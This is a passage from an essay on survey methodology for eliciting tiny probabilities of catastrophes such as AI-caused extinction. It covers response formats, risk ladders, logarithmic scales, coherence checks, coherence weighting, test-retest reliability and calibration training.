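The perceived risk from AI relative to other threats hardly changed. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. This suggests that the public has a steadier idea of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of them is. But the evidence is weak, because the two medians can come from different people.

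### Several changes at once

The second survey changed the format and added examples, some of them extremely rare. Respondents were also answering the same question again, which may have suggested to them that their first answer was wrong. Any of these changes could have lowered the median, so we can't tell how much of the drop was due to the "1 in X" format alone.

An experiment could separate them by assigning new respondents at random to different versions:

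| Versions to compare | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| Percentages and "1 in X", both without examples | The format |
| "1 in X" without examples, and with common events such as a coin flip | Seeing examples at all |
| "1 in X" with common events only, and with very rare events added | The range of the examples |
| Percentages without examples, and with rare events written as percentages (0.00001%) | Rare examples without the odds format |
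| A first and a second answer in the same format | Being asked twice |

The changes may also reinforce each other. Suppose the median is 5% in plain percentages, 0.1% in plain odds, and 0.01% in percentages with rare examples. Switching to odds alone then lowers it by a factor of 50, and adding rare examples alone lowers it by a factor of 500. If the two effects were independent, together they would lower it by a factor of 25,000, to 1 in 500,000. A median of 1 in 15 million would mean that rare examples have a much stronger effect when people answer in odds.

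The format alone could suggest how large the answer should be, because people mostly see percentages in weather forecasts and election coverage, where the numbers are rarely tiny, and "1 in X" in connection with lotteries. A list that goes down to 1 in 10 million also suggests that such numbers are normal answers, so either the format or the list could be the cause.

Karger's team also tried a list without its rarest examples, and several respondents gave the lowest number on it. Karger thought these people might be poor judges of small probabilities, or might just want to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answers show how they would rank extinction but not what probability they give it. The original median for extinction, 1 in 15 million, was also only slightly below the 1 in 10 million given for the newborn president example.

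### Risk ladders

A *risk ladder* lists familiar risks in order of probability so that people can judge an unfamiliar risk by comparing it with them. Researchers had studied ladders mainly as a way to explain risks to people. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments on whether ladders or similar comparisons also help people estimate how likely rare hazards are.

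Participants answered on different numerical scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of their estimates. Showing participants other risks for comparison did not weaken this effect or bring their numbers into closer agreement with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. The comparisons tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, but they changed estimates for more common hazards less.

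The format can matter a great deal even when people see comparisons, and it probably contributed to the drop in the XPT survey. The examples probably contributed too, since comparisons lowered the highest estimates of rare events in these experiments. But the experiments were about hazards with known frequencies and used "1 in x" and "x in 100,000" rather than percentages, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 750,000-fold drop came from the format and how much from the examples.

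Comparisons can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez, the interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and suggested answers from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Rodriguez guessed below 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning, and changed the answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct figure was around 1 in 50,000.

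One successful guess proves little, as Karger acknowledged, but it shows how a comparison can help. Rodriguez went well past the number for lightning, rather than just moving toward it, because Rodriguez had a reason to think stings were deadlier. Few people have a similar reason for placing human extinction above or below death by lightning. Without one, they may use the list only to learn which numbers count as small.

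### Scales with more small options

In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (1995), Paul Slovic and John Monahan asked people how likely psychiatric patients were to harm someone. The answers depended strongly on the response scale, and Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had no consistent numerical probability in mind. With Donald MacGregor, they later tested forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (2000). Clinicians whose scale had more options for small probabilities judged the same patients less likely to be violent. Teaching clinicians how to make such judgments didn't remove the difference.

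For example, suppose a clinician considers a patient fairly safe and therefore picks the third option from the bottom. That option is 20% on a scale of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and 2% on a scale of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and so on. The clinician's opinion of the patient is the same in both cases, but the reported probability differs by a factor of ten.

The *magnifier scale* is meant to offer small options without crowding out the large ones. It is a line from 0% to 100% on which a drawing of a magnifying glass enlarges the part between 0% and 1%. In *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale for Assessing Risk Perceptions* (2005), Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues found that it lowered estimates as intended. But it also lowered them for events with a probability well above 1%, for which the enlarged part should have been irrelevant. So the magnifier lowers other people's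 answers as well as letting people with tiny probabilities in mind report them.

The difference between the scales disappeared when participants received numerical information about the risk. This fits the idea that a scale most influences people who don't already have a number in mind. If so, respondents to catastrophe surveys who have previously made an estimate should give nearly the same answer with or without the magnifier, which a survey could test.

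In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman compared three response formats in a Dutch national survey: typing a percentage, marking a plain line, and marking a line with a magnifier that appeared when respondents clicked. Respondents gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% on both lines than when typing, especially if they were weak with numbers. Answers in all three formats were related to people's actual health and behavior, and where the formats differed, the lines did slightly better. Respondents liked the plain line best. But the questions were about events such as catching the flu, so they hardly tested whether people can distinguish 0.1% from one in a million.

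*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who felt uncomfortable marking probabilities about cancer of the esophagus on a line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1, because it gave them so little to go by. When they put several answers on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look nice. A survey that asks people to mark the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and AI on one line might get evenly spaced answers for the same reason.

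### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same amount of space. *The Improbability Scale* proposes one for general use, defined as

IS = −log₁₀(*p*)

where *p* is the probability. A certain event scores 0, and each additional point makes an event ten times less likely. Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, a particular person's birthday falling tomorrow scores 2.6, a royal flush in the next five-card deal scores 5.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's two medians for extinction would be 1.3 and 7.2, so the first lies between the dice and the birthday and the second between the royal flush and the jackpot.

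Random clicks would distort the mean less on a logarithmic scale from certainty to one in a billion. In the earlier example, random clicks by 5% of respondents on a percentage scale raised the mean from 0.1% to about 2.6%. On the logarithmic scale, random clicks average about 4.8%, so the mean would be only 0.34%.

But the designer has to choose where the scale ends, which affects the answers. The middle of a scale that ends at 1 in a million is 1 in 1,000, while the middle of one that ends at 1 in a billion is about 1 in 32,000. A respondent who marks the middle to express uncertainty therefore gives an answer about 30 times lower on the longer scale. People would also have to get used to a scale on which a higher score means a smaller risk.

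The "1 in X" format has the same drawback. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is more than 500. Someone who makes this mistake when filling in a blank would write a huge X to express great alarm, and the analyst would record a tiny probability. We don't know whether anyone in the XPT survey did this. A follow-up question that restates the answer in words ("You think this is less likely than winning the lottery?") would reveal the mistake.

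Even people who understand the arithmetic can react differently to equal probabilities. In three experiments, Denes-Raj and colleagues found that an unlikely event seems less likely when its probability is written with small numbers, such as 1 in 20, than with larger ones, such as 10 in 200. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving a probability in more than one format to limit such effects. An online survey could do this by showing "1 in 20" and "5 out of every 100" as soon as someone chooses 5%. A second format would be easy to add, but it may not remove the effect of the response scale, since comparison risks didn't remove it in the ladder experiments.

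### Tests on known death rates

The true probability of human extinction is unknown, but researchers can test a response format on causes of death with good statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. People overestimated rare causes such as tornadoes and underestimated common ones such as diabetes. As a reference point, the researchers told some participants that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both statements were true, but people who heard the smaller number gave lower estimates for other causes.

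Fischhoff and MacGregor compared response formats directly in *Judged Lethality* (1983). They asked some people how many die out of every 100,000 who have a certain illness or accident, and others how many survive for each person who dies. The second question is very close to "1 in X", because 99 survivors for each death means that 1 in 100 dies. The typical answers, converted to deaths per 100,000 cases, were roughly as follows:

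| Cause | Asked for deaths per 100,000 | Asked for survivors per death | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 390 | 26 | 1 |
| Heart attack | 13,000 | 130 | 16,000 |

Fischhoff and MacGregor's question about survivors drew lower answers than their direct question for both influenza and heart attacks, which helped only when the true value was low. For influenza, the survivor question gave an answer 26 times too high, compared with 390 times too high for the direct question. For heart attacks, it gave an answer more than 100 times too low, while the direct question came close. If they had asked only about influenza, the survivor question would have looked like the better method.

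A response format should therefore pass a test on both common and rare hazards before researchers use it to ask about extinction. Good average accuracy on rare hazards isn't enough, because any format that pushes answers down would achieve it. The test should also check whether people can tell the hazards apart. Respondents judged heart attacks to be about 33 times as deadly as influenza in the direct format but only 5 times as deadly in the survivor format, while the true ratio was about 16,000.

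The Forecasting Research Institute has been working on such tests. In 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and medium probability. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether this would hold in the full sample.

A format that produces accurate answers about known hazards might not do so for extinction, which has no past cases to go by. Karger proposes intermediate steps, such as asking for the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. Past death rates still help with that question, but the respondent also has to think about how technology might change them. If a format stays accurate as past data become less relevant, researchers have more reason to use it for events with no data.

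### A real belief or a new anchor

One argument for the odds format is that tiny probabilities are hard to express as percentages. A person who thinks extinction is about as likely as winning a lottery has to write something like 0.00001% and count the zeros. *The case for reducing existential risk* says that people seldom give such an answer unless the survey offers it. It also describes polls by Spencer Greenberg in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from climate change was around 1 in 3 when the question gave no deadline, and 1% when it specified the next 50 years. One percent is the smallest whole percentage above zero, so some of those respondents might have gone lower if the scale had made it easy.

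On this view, the scale in the first survey was too coarse for people's beliefs, and in the second they could report what they had thought all along. The examples supplied knowledge that most people lack. Karger suspects that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, a list that includes both helps them express a belief they already have.

The second survey may instead have replaced one arbitrary number with another. The best evidence for this is that some respondents chose the lowest number on the shortened list. Someone who definitely believed the odds were 1 in 15 million would have given a lower one. The anchoring effects described earlier also make people likely to stay close to examples they have just compared with extinction.

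It is also doubtful that many people would stand by odds of 1 in 15 million, which make human extinction by 2100 fifty times less likely than one person's death from lightning. A survey could ask respondents which of the two is more likely, without giving any numbers. If most chose extinction, the odds they gave would not express what they believe.

The number also looks too low as a forecast. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so if humans faced the same risk as a typical mammal, the chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would be about 1 in 13,000, even without nuclear weapons or AI. Humans are far more widespread and resourceful than most mammals, so their natural risk is probably lower, but an estimate more than a thousand times lower needs justification. The mammal comparison doesn't support 5% either. Both answers could be wrong, and the public may have no belief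 precise enough for either survey to record.

A large change between formats is therefore mainly a reason to put little weight on either number. The medians differed by a factor of 750,000, which rules out a single firm belief for most respondents. If they had been 5% and 1 in 25, we could reasonably have concluded that people had a rough probability in mind.

### Are experts affected too?

As of September 2024, Karger's team had not given the odds version to experts or superforecasters, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller effect on them. Most of the XPT's experts had thought about these risks before and may have arrived with an estimate. Superforecasters work with probabilities regularly and should find it easy to convert 0.1% to 1 in 1,000. And in the magnifier experiment, the scale made no difference to people who had numerical information.

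Even if experts are much less affected than the public, the effect on their answers could still be large. In the public survey, the median for extinction from AI fell by about 5.8 orders of magnitude. If the XPT's AI experts, whose final median was 3%, moved only a tenth as far, they would say about 0.8%. If they moved half as far, they would say about 1 in 26,000. Experts would be less affected than the public in both cases, but a policymaker would probably treat the two estimates very differently.

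Professional knowledge doesn't guarantee protection from these effects, as the forensic clinicians showed. Experts may also be new to the question they are asked. A researcher who builds image generators may know a great deal about AI but never have estimated the risk of extinction before taking the survey. The XPT's experts, who signed up for months of forecasting, are a poor guide to how such a person would respond.

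The ESPAI provides direct evidence on AI researchers, but about timing rather than small probabilities. It randomly assigns respondents one of two versions of a question about human-level AI. In the *fixed-years* version, they state the probability that it will exist after a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they state the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% or 90%. A person with one consistent forecast should give matching answers to both versions, and random assignment means the two groups should hold the same beliefs on average.

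Their answers nevertheless differed by a factor of two. They gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years in the fixed-years version and within 17 years in the fixed-probabilities version. If we assume that the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance within 34 years means a 29% chance within 17 years. Similar researchers therefore effectively gave a 29% chance within 17 years in one version and 50% in the other.

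That is a factor of about 2.4 in odds, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, compared with almost 6 orders of magnitude in the public's answers about extinction. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ, and a percentage scale works best near 50%, where the ESPAI answers lie. Still, the result shows that question format can affect AI researchers' answers even about their own field.

Other changes of wording can matter even more. In the 2023 round of the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. The two descriptions are not quite equivalent, but it is hard to explain a 69-year gap by that difference.

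Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, tested both types of question on 1,147 people recruited online. Participants forecast quantities on various topics in a series of surveys, and the first and fifth repeated some questions in the opposite format. Questions that fixed the probability and asked for the quantity gave more reliable answers. This slightly favors the version of the ESPAI question that gave 17 years, but reliable answers can be consistently wrong, and most of the participants were presumably not AI researchers.

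Fixing the probability could also be useful in a survey about extinction, because respondents would not have to invent a small number. They would instead say by what year the chance of human extinction will have reached 1 in 1,000, or 1%, or that it never will. Someone who answers "1% by 2050" in 2026 implies a chance of about 3% by 2100 if the yearly risk stays constant. Because the question would contain the probabilities, a survey that asked about 10% might make extinction seem more likely than one that asked about 1 in a million. Different respondents should therefore get different probabilities, as with the examples for "1 in X".

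*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, used the fixed-date and fixed-probability versions for another unfamiliar subject, whether AI systems will have experiences of their own. Its instructions explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean and describe anything below 50% as "more likely not to occur than to occur". That explanation is clear enough for most questions, but it would not help respondents choose between 40% and one in a billion for extinction, because it puts both in the same category.

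## Checking answers against each other

Nobody can tell from a single answer of 5% how much of it is noise. A second answer from the same person to a related question helps, because the two can be checked for consistency. If someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at 5% and from any cause at 3%, either one of the answers contains an error or the person holds conflicting beliefs. This check doesn't require knowing the true risk.

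### Four rules

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) defines a set of probabilities as coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. Four rules that follow from this definition are useful in catastrophe surveys:

| Rule | Formula | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A part can't be more likely than the whole | P(extinction from AI) ≤ P(extinction from any cause) | 5% from AI, 3% from any cause |
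| A later deadline can't make an event less likely | P(extinction by 2050) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) | 4% by 2050, 2% by 2100 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | P(extinction) + P(survival) = 100% | 5% extinction, 90% survival |
| Conditional answers average to the overall answer | P(E) = P(A) × P(E if A) + P(not A) × P(E if not A) | 5% if A, 1% if not A, 0.5% overall |

In the last row, E could be extinction by 2100 and A the arrival of human-level AI by then. Someone who gives A a 60% chance should put extinction at 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1% = 3.4%. Even if we don't know how likely they think A is, we can check that their overall answer lies between 1% and 5%. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, also collects conditional forecasts.

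Some consistency checks catch more errors than others. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts a description of a detained person and asked how likely the person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. The person had to belong to exactly one, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%. On average, they added up to 154% among analysts who did not use a structured technique that intelligence agencies recommend, and 177% among those who did. When the analysts judged whether the person came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to 98% and 95% respectively. A survey that asked only about an event and its opposite would have missed the problem.

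Mandel and colleagues had expected this from *support theory*, which holds that possibilities seem more likely in total when a question lists them separately. Costello and Watts's model of noisy memory predicts the same pattern. If people misread a share *d* of their memories, their probabilities for two opposite outcomes still add up to 100%, but those for four mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100% + 2*d*. To produce the analysts' totals, *d* would have to be about 27% in one group and 39% in the other, compared with about 25% in the weather experiments. Under either explanation, researchers learn more by asking about several causes of extinction than by asking about extinction and survival.

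### Showing respondents what their answers imply

An online survey can apply these rules while people are still answering. If someone gives a 2% chance of extinction from AI and a 2.5% chance from any cause, the next screen could show the message, "Your answers imply that AI accounts for 80% of the risk. Is that what you think?" The respondent could then keep both numbers or change either one.

If a respondent answers 5% for AI and 3% for any cause, the screen should show the conflict without suggesting a solution. Lowering the first answer to 3% or raising the second to 5% would resolve it, and only the respondent knows which is closer to what they think. Respondents with coherent answers should also see what their answers imply, because otherwise the screen will become a signal that something is wrong. Researchers should keep the original answers too, because the revised ones no longer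 show how much noise there was.

A survey can also ask directly how many times as likely one event is as another. According to *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, recent research has found advantages in deriving probabilities from such ratios. This could suit the public's views on extinction, since AI's perceived share of the risk hardly changed when the probabilities people gave fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. But at least one answer must still be an ordinary probability, and any error in it carries over to the probabilities derived from it.

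Another option is to ask for the order of magnitude first. Respondents choose between bands such as "1 in 10 to 1 in 100" and "1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000", and then pick a number within the band. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 50,000 is then less likely to settle for 1%, and a slip in the second step can change the answer by a factor of ten at most. But where the list of bands ends can affect the answers, as it can on a logarithmic scale. To measure this effect, a survey could end the list at 1 in 10,000 for half the respondents and at 1 in a billion for the rest.

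Some designs make incoherent answers impossible. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Analysts then don't have to interpret a total such as 154%, but they also can't see how confused a respondent was.

### Adjusting incoherent answers

After the survey, analysts can change incoherent answers just enough to make them fit together. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, someone gives four exclusive possibilities probabilities of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 120%. The closest coherent set is 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The distance between the two sets measures how incoherent the answers were:

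√(0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.10

There is a good mathematical argument for adjusting incoherent answers. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better no matter what happens. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 10% chance and no rain an 80% chance. Adding 5 points to each brings the total to 100%. The sum of the squared errors then falls from 1.45 to 1.445 if it rains, and from 0.05 to 0.045 if it stays dry.

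Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, tried this on five sets of real forecasts. Business students, basketball fans and others had each judged 34 events, including combinations such as two things both happening. The table gives average Brier scores, for which lower is better:

| Subject | Original answers | Each person's answers adjusted | Simple average of the group | Group's answers adjusted together |
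|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Adjusting each person's answers reduced the score by 9% to 19%. Adjusting the group's answers together gave scores 3% to 14% lower than simple averaging. Some of these forecasters had a lot of room to improve, since answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

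More accurate answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. In the study of analysts, adjusting each set of four guesses to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. But when Mandel and colleagues made the same adjustment to random numbers, which reflect no belief, the average error fell by 36%, from 33 points to 21.

The standard adjustment also works poorly for very small probabilities, because it measures changes in percentage points. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 3% from AI, 0.1% from nuclear war, 0.1% from a pandemic and 1% from any cause. The three separate causes add up to 3.2%, more than the total. The closest coherent set is 2% for AI, 2% for any cause, and 0% for both nuclear war and pandemics, so the adjustment rules out two risks that the respondent took seriously. Dividing all three causes by 3.2 would keep their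 ratios and match the total of 1%, but this assumes the total was correct.

For the same reason, the distance can be small even when the error is large. A respondent who gives a 0.01% chance of extinction from AI and a 0.001% chance from any cause is wrong by at least a factor of ten, but the distance to the nearest coherent answers is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Analysts who study small probabilities should measure incoherence in log odds or as a ratio.

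### Giving coherent people more weight

Analysts can also give people with incoherent answers less weight in the average. One formula is

weight = exp(−β × incoherence)

where β sets how heavy the penalty is. Someone who gives four exclusive possibilities 50% each has an incoherence of 0.5. With β = 5, their answers count only 8.2% as much as those of a perfectly coherent person.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues tested several such formulas on two earlier data sets in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. In the first, 58 psychology students had judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or one of the two was the first man on the moon. Coherence weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4% compared with equal weighting. In the second, 2,858 people had worked out probabilities about the genes of two fictional turtle species from statistics they were given, and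 the reduction was up to 38.0%. Both figures are the best results from many combinations of formula and group size.

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports improvements of up to 30%, but this support is not fully independent, because the data on the 58 students come from the same research. Mandel and colleagues got a slightly worse result when they weighted the intelligence analysts by coherence than when they weighted them equally.

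Collins and colleagues suggest two reasons the method can work. In the turtle task, people who applied the rules of probability correctly got the right answer, so coherence and accuracy were nearly the same thing. In the trivia task, anyone who knew that Armstrong was first would answer 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either, which is coherent even if they have never heard of the rules.

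I doubt that either reason applies to extinction. Nobody can work out its probability from the rules, and no respondent knows the answer as a fact. Coherence on other subjects might still identify careful thinkers, but in the trivia task, students' coherence on the other 59 topics predicted their accuracy on a topic much less well than their coherence on that topic did. Coherence weighting is therefore more useful for finding answers to recheck than for deciding whose estimate of extinction to trust.

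These methods don't require everyone to answer every question. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* describes a way to combine answers when experts skip events they would rather not judge. A virologist could then estimate the risk from pandemics without inventing a number for AI.

### When losing control of AI seemed likelier than any disaster from AI

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It also asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Yet the median answer was 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control.

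Grace (2022), who led the survey, suggested that this might be only because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. On another survey question with a median of 5%, 48% of respondents answered 10% or more, so a small shift could have doubled the median, as one did in 2023. With 150 people answering each of two questions, the share answering 10% or more typically differs between the groups by about 6 percentage points by chance alone.

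Chance may not fully explain this, because the difference in 2023 went the same way. Another possibility is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge a specific combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. Predd and colleagues note that even experts make this mistake. "Inability to control" AI gives respondents a story to imagine, while "AI advances" doesn't, so the narrower question could produce higher answers even though it covers fewer disasters.

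AI Impacts could test whether answers are coherent by asking the same people both questions. If each person gives catastrophe from loss of control a probability no higher than catastrophe from AI in general, the median for loss of control can't be higher either. A higher median for loss of control would therefore show that at least some people had given incoherent answers, which the 2022 medians can't show.

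If each respondent's probabilities add up correctly, the means will too, but the medians may not. Suppose three people each put the risk of extinction at 10%, but one attributes all of it to AI, one to nuclear war and one to a pandemic. The median is then 0% for each cause and 10% for all causes together.

### Ten million deaths or 800 million

Surveys may seem to disagree about a risk because their questions were about different events. In the XPT, a nuclear catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A later survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network used a threshold of 10 million deaths. In that survey, the median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among nuclear experts and 1% among superforecasters.

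Any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million, so

P(at least 800 million deaths) = P(at least 10 million) × P(at least 800 million if at least 10 million)

The larger catastrophe can't be more likely than the smaller one, but the rules of probability don't determine how much less likely it should be. That depends on how nuclear wars would unfold, so a death toll 80 times as high need not be one-eightieth as likely. A few bombs on large cities could kill 10 million people. To kill 800 million, a war would have to spread to other countries or cause a famine, because even killing everyone in the United States and Russia would fall short of that number.

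Someone who expects most nuclear wars to stop early might think that only 2% of those that kill at least 10 million people would kill at least 800 million. If they put the chance of 10 million deaths at 1%, they should put the chance of 800 million at 0.02%. Someone who expects escalation and famine might say 50% instead of 2%, which gives 0.5%. These two people disagree by a factor of 25 about the larger catastrophe, but both are coherent. A person who answers 1% to both questions is claiming that practically every nuclear war that kills 10 million people also kills 800 million, which is hard to defend.

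We can also set a lower limit, because extinction is one way more than 10% of humanity could die. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2050 was 0.01%. If the superforecasters in the two surveys thought alike, and we ignore the small difference in deadlines, their probability for a war that kills 10% of humanity should lie between about 0.01% and 1%. These limits differ by a factor of 100, so comparing the surveys can reveal only a very large inconsistency.

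An experiment that randomly assigned respondents a threshold of 10 million, 100 million or 800 million deaths would be more informative. If the medians were about the same, people would probably be ignoring the number and answering a vaguer question, such as how likely a terrible nuclear war is.

### Asking the same question again

*Test-retest* checks compare a person's answers to the same question on two occasions. If people's beliefs stay the same and their random errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the *reliability* of the question:

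reliability = variance of beliefs / (variance of beliefs + variance of random error)

Suppose people's answers have a median of 0.1% and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and answers on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.6 on a log scale. Then 60% of the variance comes from stable differences between people and 40% from random error. The standard deviation of the beliefs alone is √0.6, or about 0.77 orders of magnitude. By the formula used earlier for the mean, the answers average 1.4%, while the beliefs alone average about 0.5%. Random error would therefore account for almost two-thirds of the mean, even though it leaves the median at 0.1%.

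We can also use this correlation to judge how seriously to take a high answer. Someone whose first answer is ten times the median should, on average, give a second answer about four times the median (10^0.6), because error probably raised the first answer.

If beliefs change between the surveys, this method counts the change as noise. A third survey can help separate the two, because random error weakens every correlation equally, while gradual changes in belief weaken the correlation between the first and third surveys the most. If the correlation is 0.6 between neighboring surveys and 0.45 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8. This calculation assumes that the question is equally reliable each time and that beliefs drift steadily, which may not hold if a dramatic news story breaks between two surveys.

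People who remember their first answer and repeat it have the opposite effect, making a question look more reliable than it is. Waiting longer between surveys reduces this but leaves more time for real changes of mind. Retesting also can't detect systematic error, such as a habit of writing 5% for every small risk.

Zhu and colleagues measured the stability of people's forecasting accuracy, not of their beliefs. Between the first and fifth surveys, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.26 when people assigned probabilities to given ranges, and 0.58 when they named quantities for given probabilities. In the second format, some people gave impossible answers, such as a 5th percentile higher than their 95th, which Zhu and colleagues took as a sign of confusion. A coherence check can catch such confusion even if the person would make the same mistake on a retest.

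### Coherent but wrong, sincere but incoherent

The public's median answers about extinction passed the part-and-whole check both in percentages and as odds. Since the answers differed so much between the two formats, at least one pair must be very wrong despite being coherent.

People can also be coherent by accident. Four participants in the turtle task answered 50% to every question, which satisfied the rules that Collins and colleagues were checking. The strictest weighting formulas gave these four people a lot of influence, and larger groups sometimes did worse because they were more likely to include one of them. People who are certain of a wrong answer can also gain influence this way, because someone who is sure that Aldrin was first on the moon will be just as coherent as someone who is sure it was Armstrong.

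The order of the questions matters too. Some of the 58 students judged related statements one after another, while others answered questions on all the other topics in between. Coherence weighting helped much more when the related statements were far apart. Students who saw them together could make their numbers consistent whether or not they knew the answer. A survey meant to measure noise should therefore separate related questions, perhaps by putting them in different rounds, while one meant to help people reach a considered answer should show them together.

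Finally, a sincere belief can be incoherent. A researcher may have settled on 5% for extinction from AI after years of reading about AI, and on 3% for extinction from any cause after reading a book about asteroids and pandemics, without comparing the two. If she lowers the first number to 3% when a survey points out the conflict, she has formed a new belief rather than revealed an old one. Giving her answers less weight would be no better, because someone who answered 0% to every extinction question without reading them would keep full weight.

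## Calibration training and the scoring of rare-event forecasts

Someone whose answers are consistent with one another may still give a 5% probability to events that happen one time in a thousand. Calibration training is meant to correct such errors. Trainees answer many questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. A person who was right on only 75% of the answers they were 90% sure of learns to say 75% when they feel equally sure again. This works fairly well for moderate probabilities. Hardly anyone has tested it on probabilities below 1%, where it is much harder to tell whether a person has improved.

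### What people learn from feedback

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Participants learned a good deal, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

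A follow-up, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), retested 15 of the trained people between three months and a year later. Each of the 500 questions had two possible answers, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more inhabitants, and participants gave a probability from 50% to 100% that they had picked the right one. Untrained people overstated their accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on average, while the trained group understated theirs by 2.9. When they said they were certain, untrained people were right 85% of the time and trained people 96%.

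Lichtenstein and Fischhoff warned that the trained group may have been lucky, because overconfidence depends on question difficulty and the new test was about as hard as the one the group had trained on.

The two psychologists also tested themselves and six others who knew the research on overconfidence. This group was right 75% of the time but only 68% sure on average, so they had overcorrected. But according to Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, telling ordinary participants to beware of overconfidence has no effect, whereas giving them personal feedback does.

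Commercial courses now teach similar skills. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after an online course that takes three to four hours. The course gives people practice questions with feedback and teaches them to assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why. It also teaches them to check their confidence by comparing it with a bet. Someone who gives a range for Toronto's population and claims to be 90% sure of it should be equally happy to bet on the range or on a game with a 90% chance of winning. If they prefer the game, their range is too narrow.

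The analysts had been overconfident about such ranges, and after the course their ranges were better calibrated. But they had already been underconfident on true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the analysts had become generally less confident rather than better at judging what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may explain part of the change.

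### An hour of training in a forecasting tournament

The largest experiments on training took place in the 2011–2015 tournament that also supplied Friedman and colleagues' data on rounding. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research teams, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to an online course that took up to an hour. The course taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, to use statistical models where possible, and to watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on analyzing politics.

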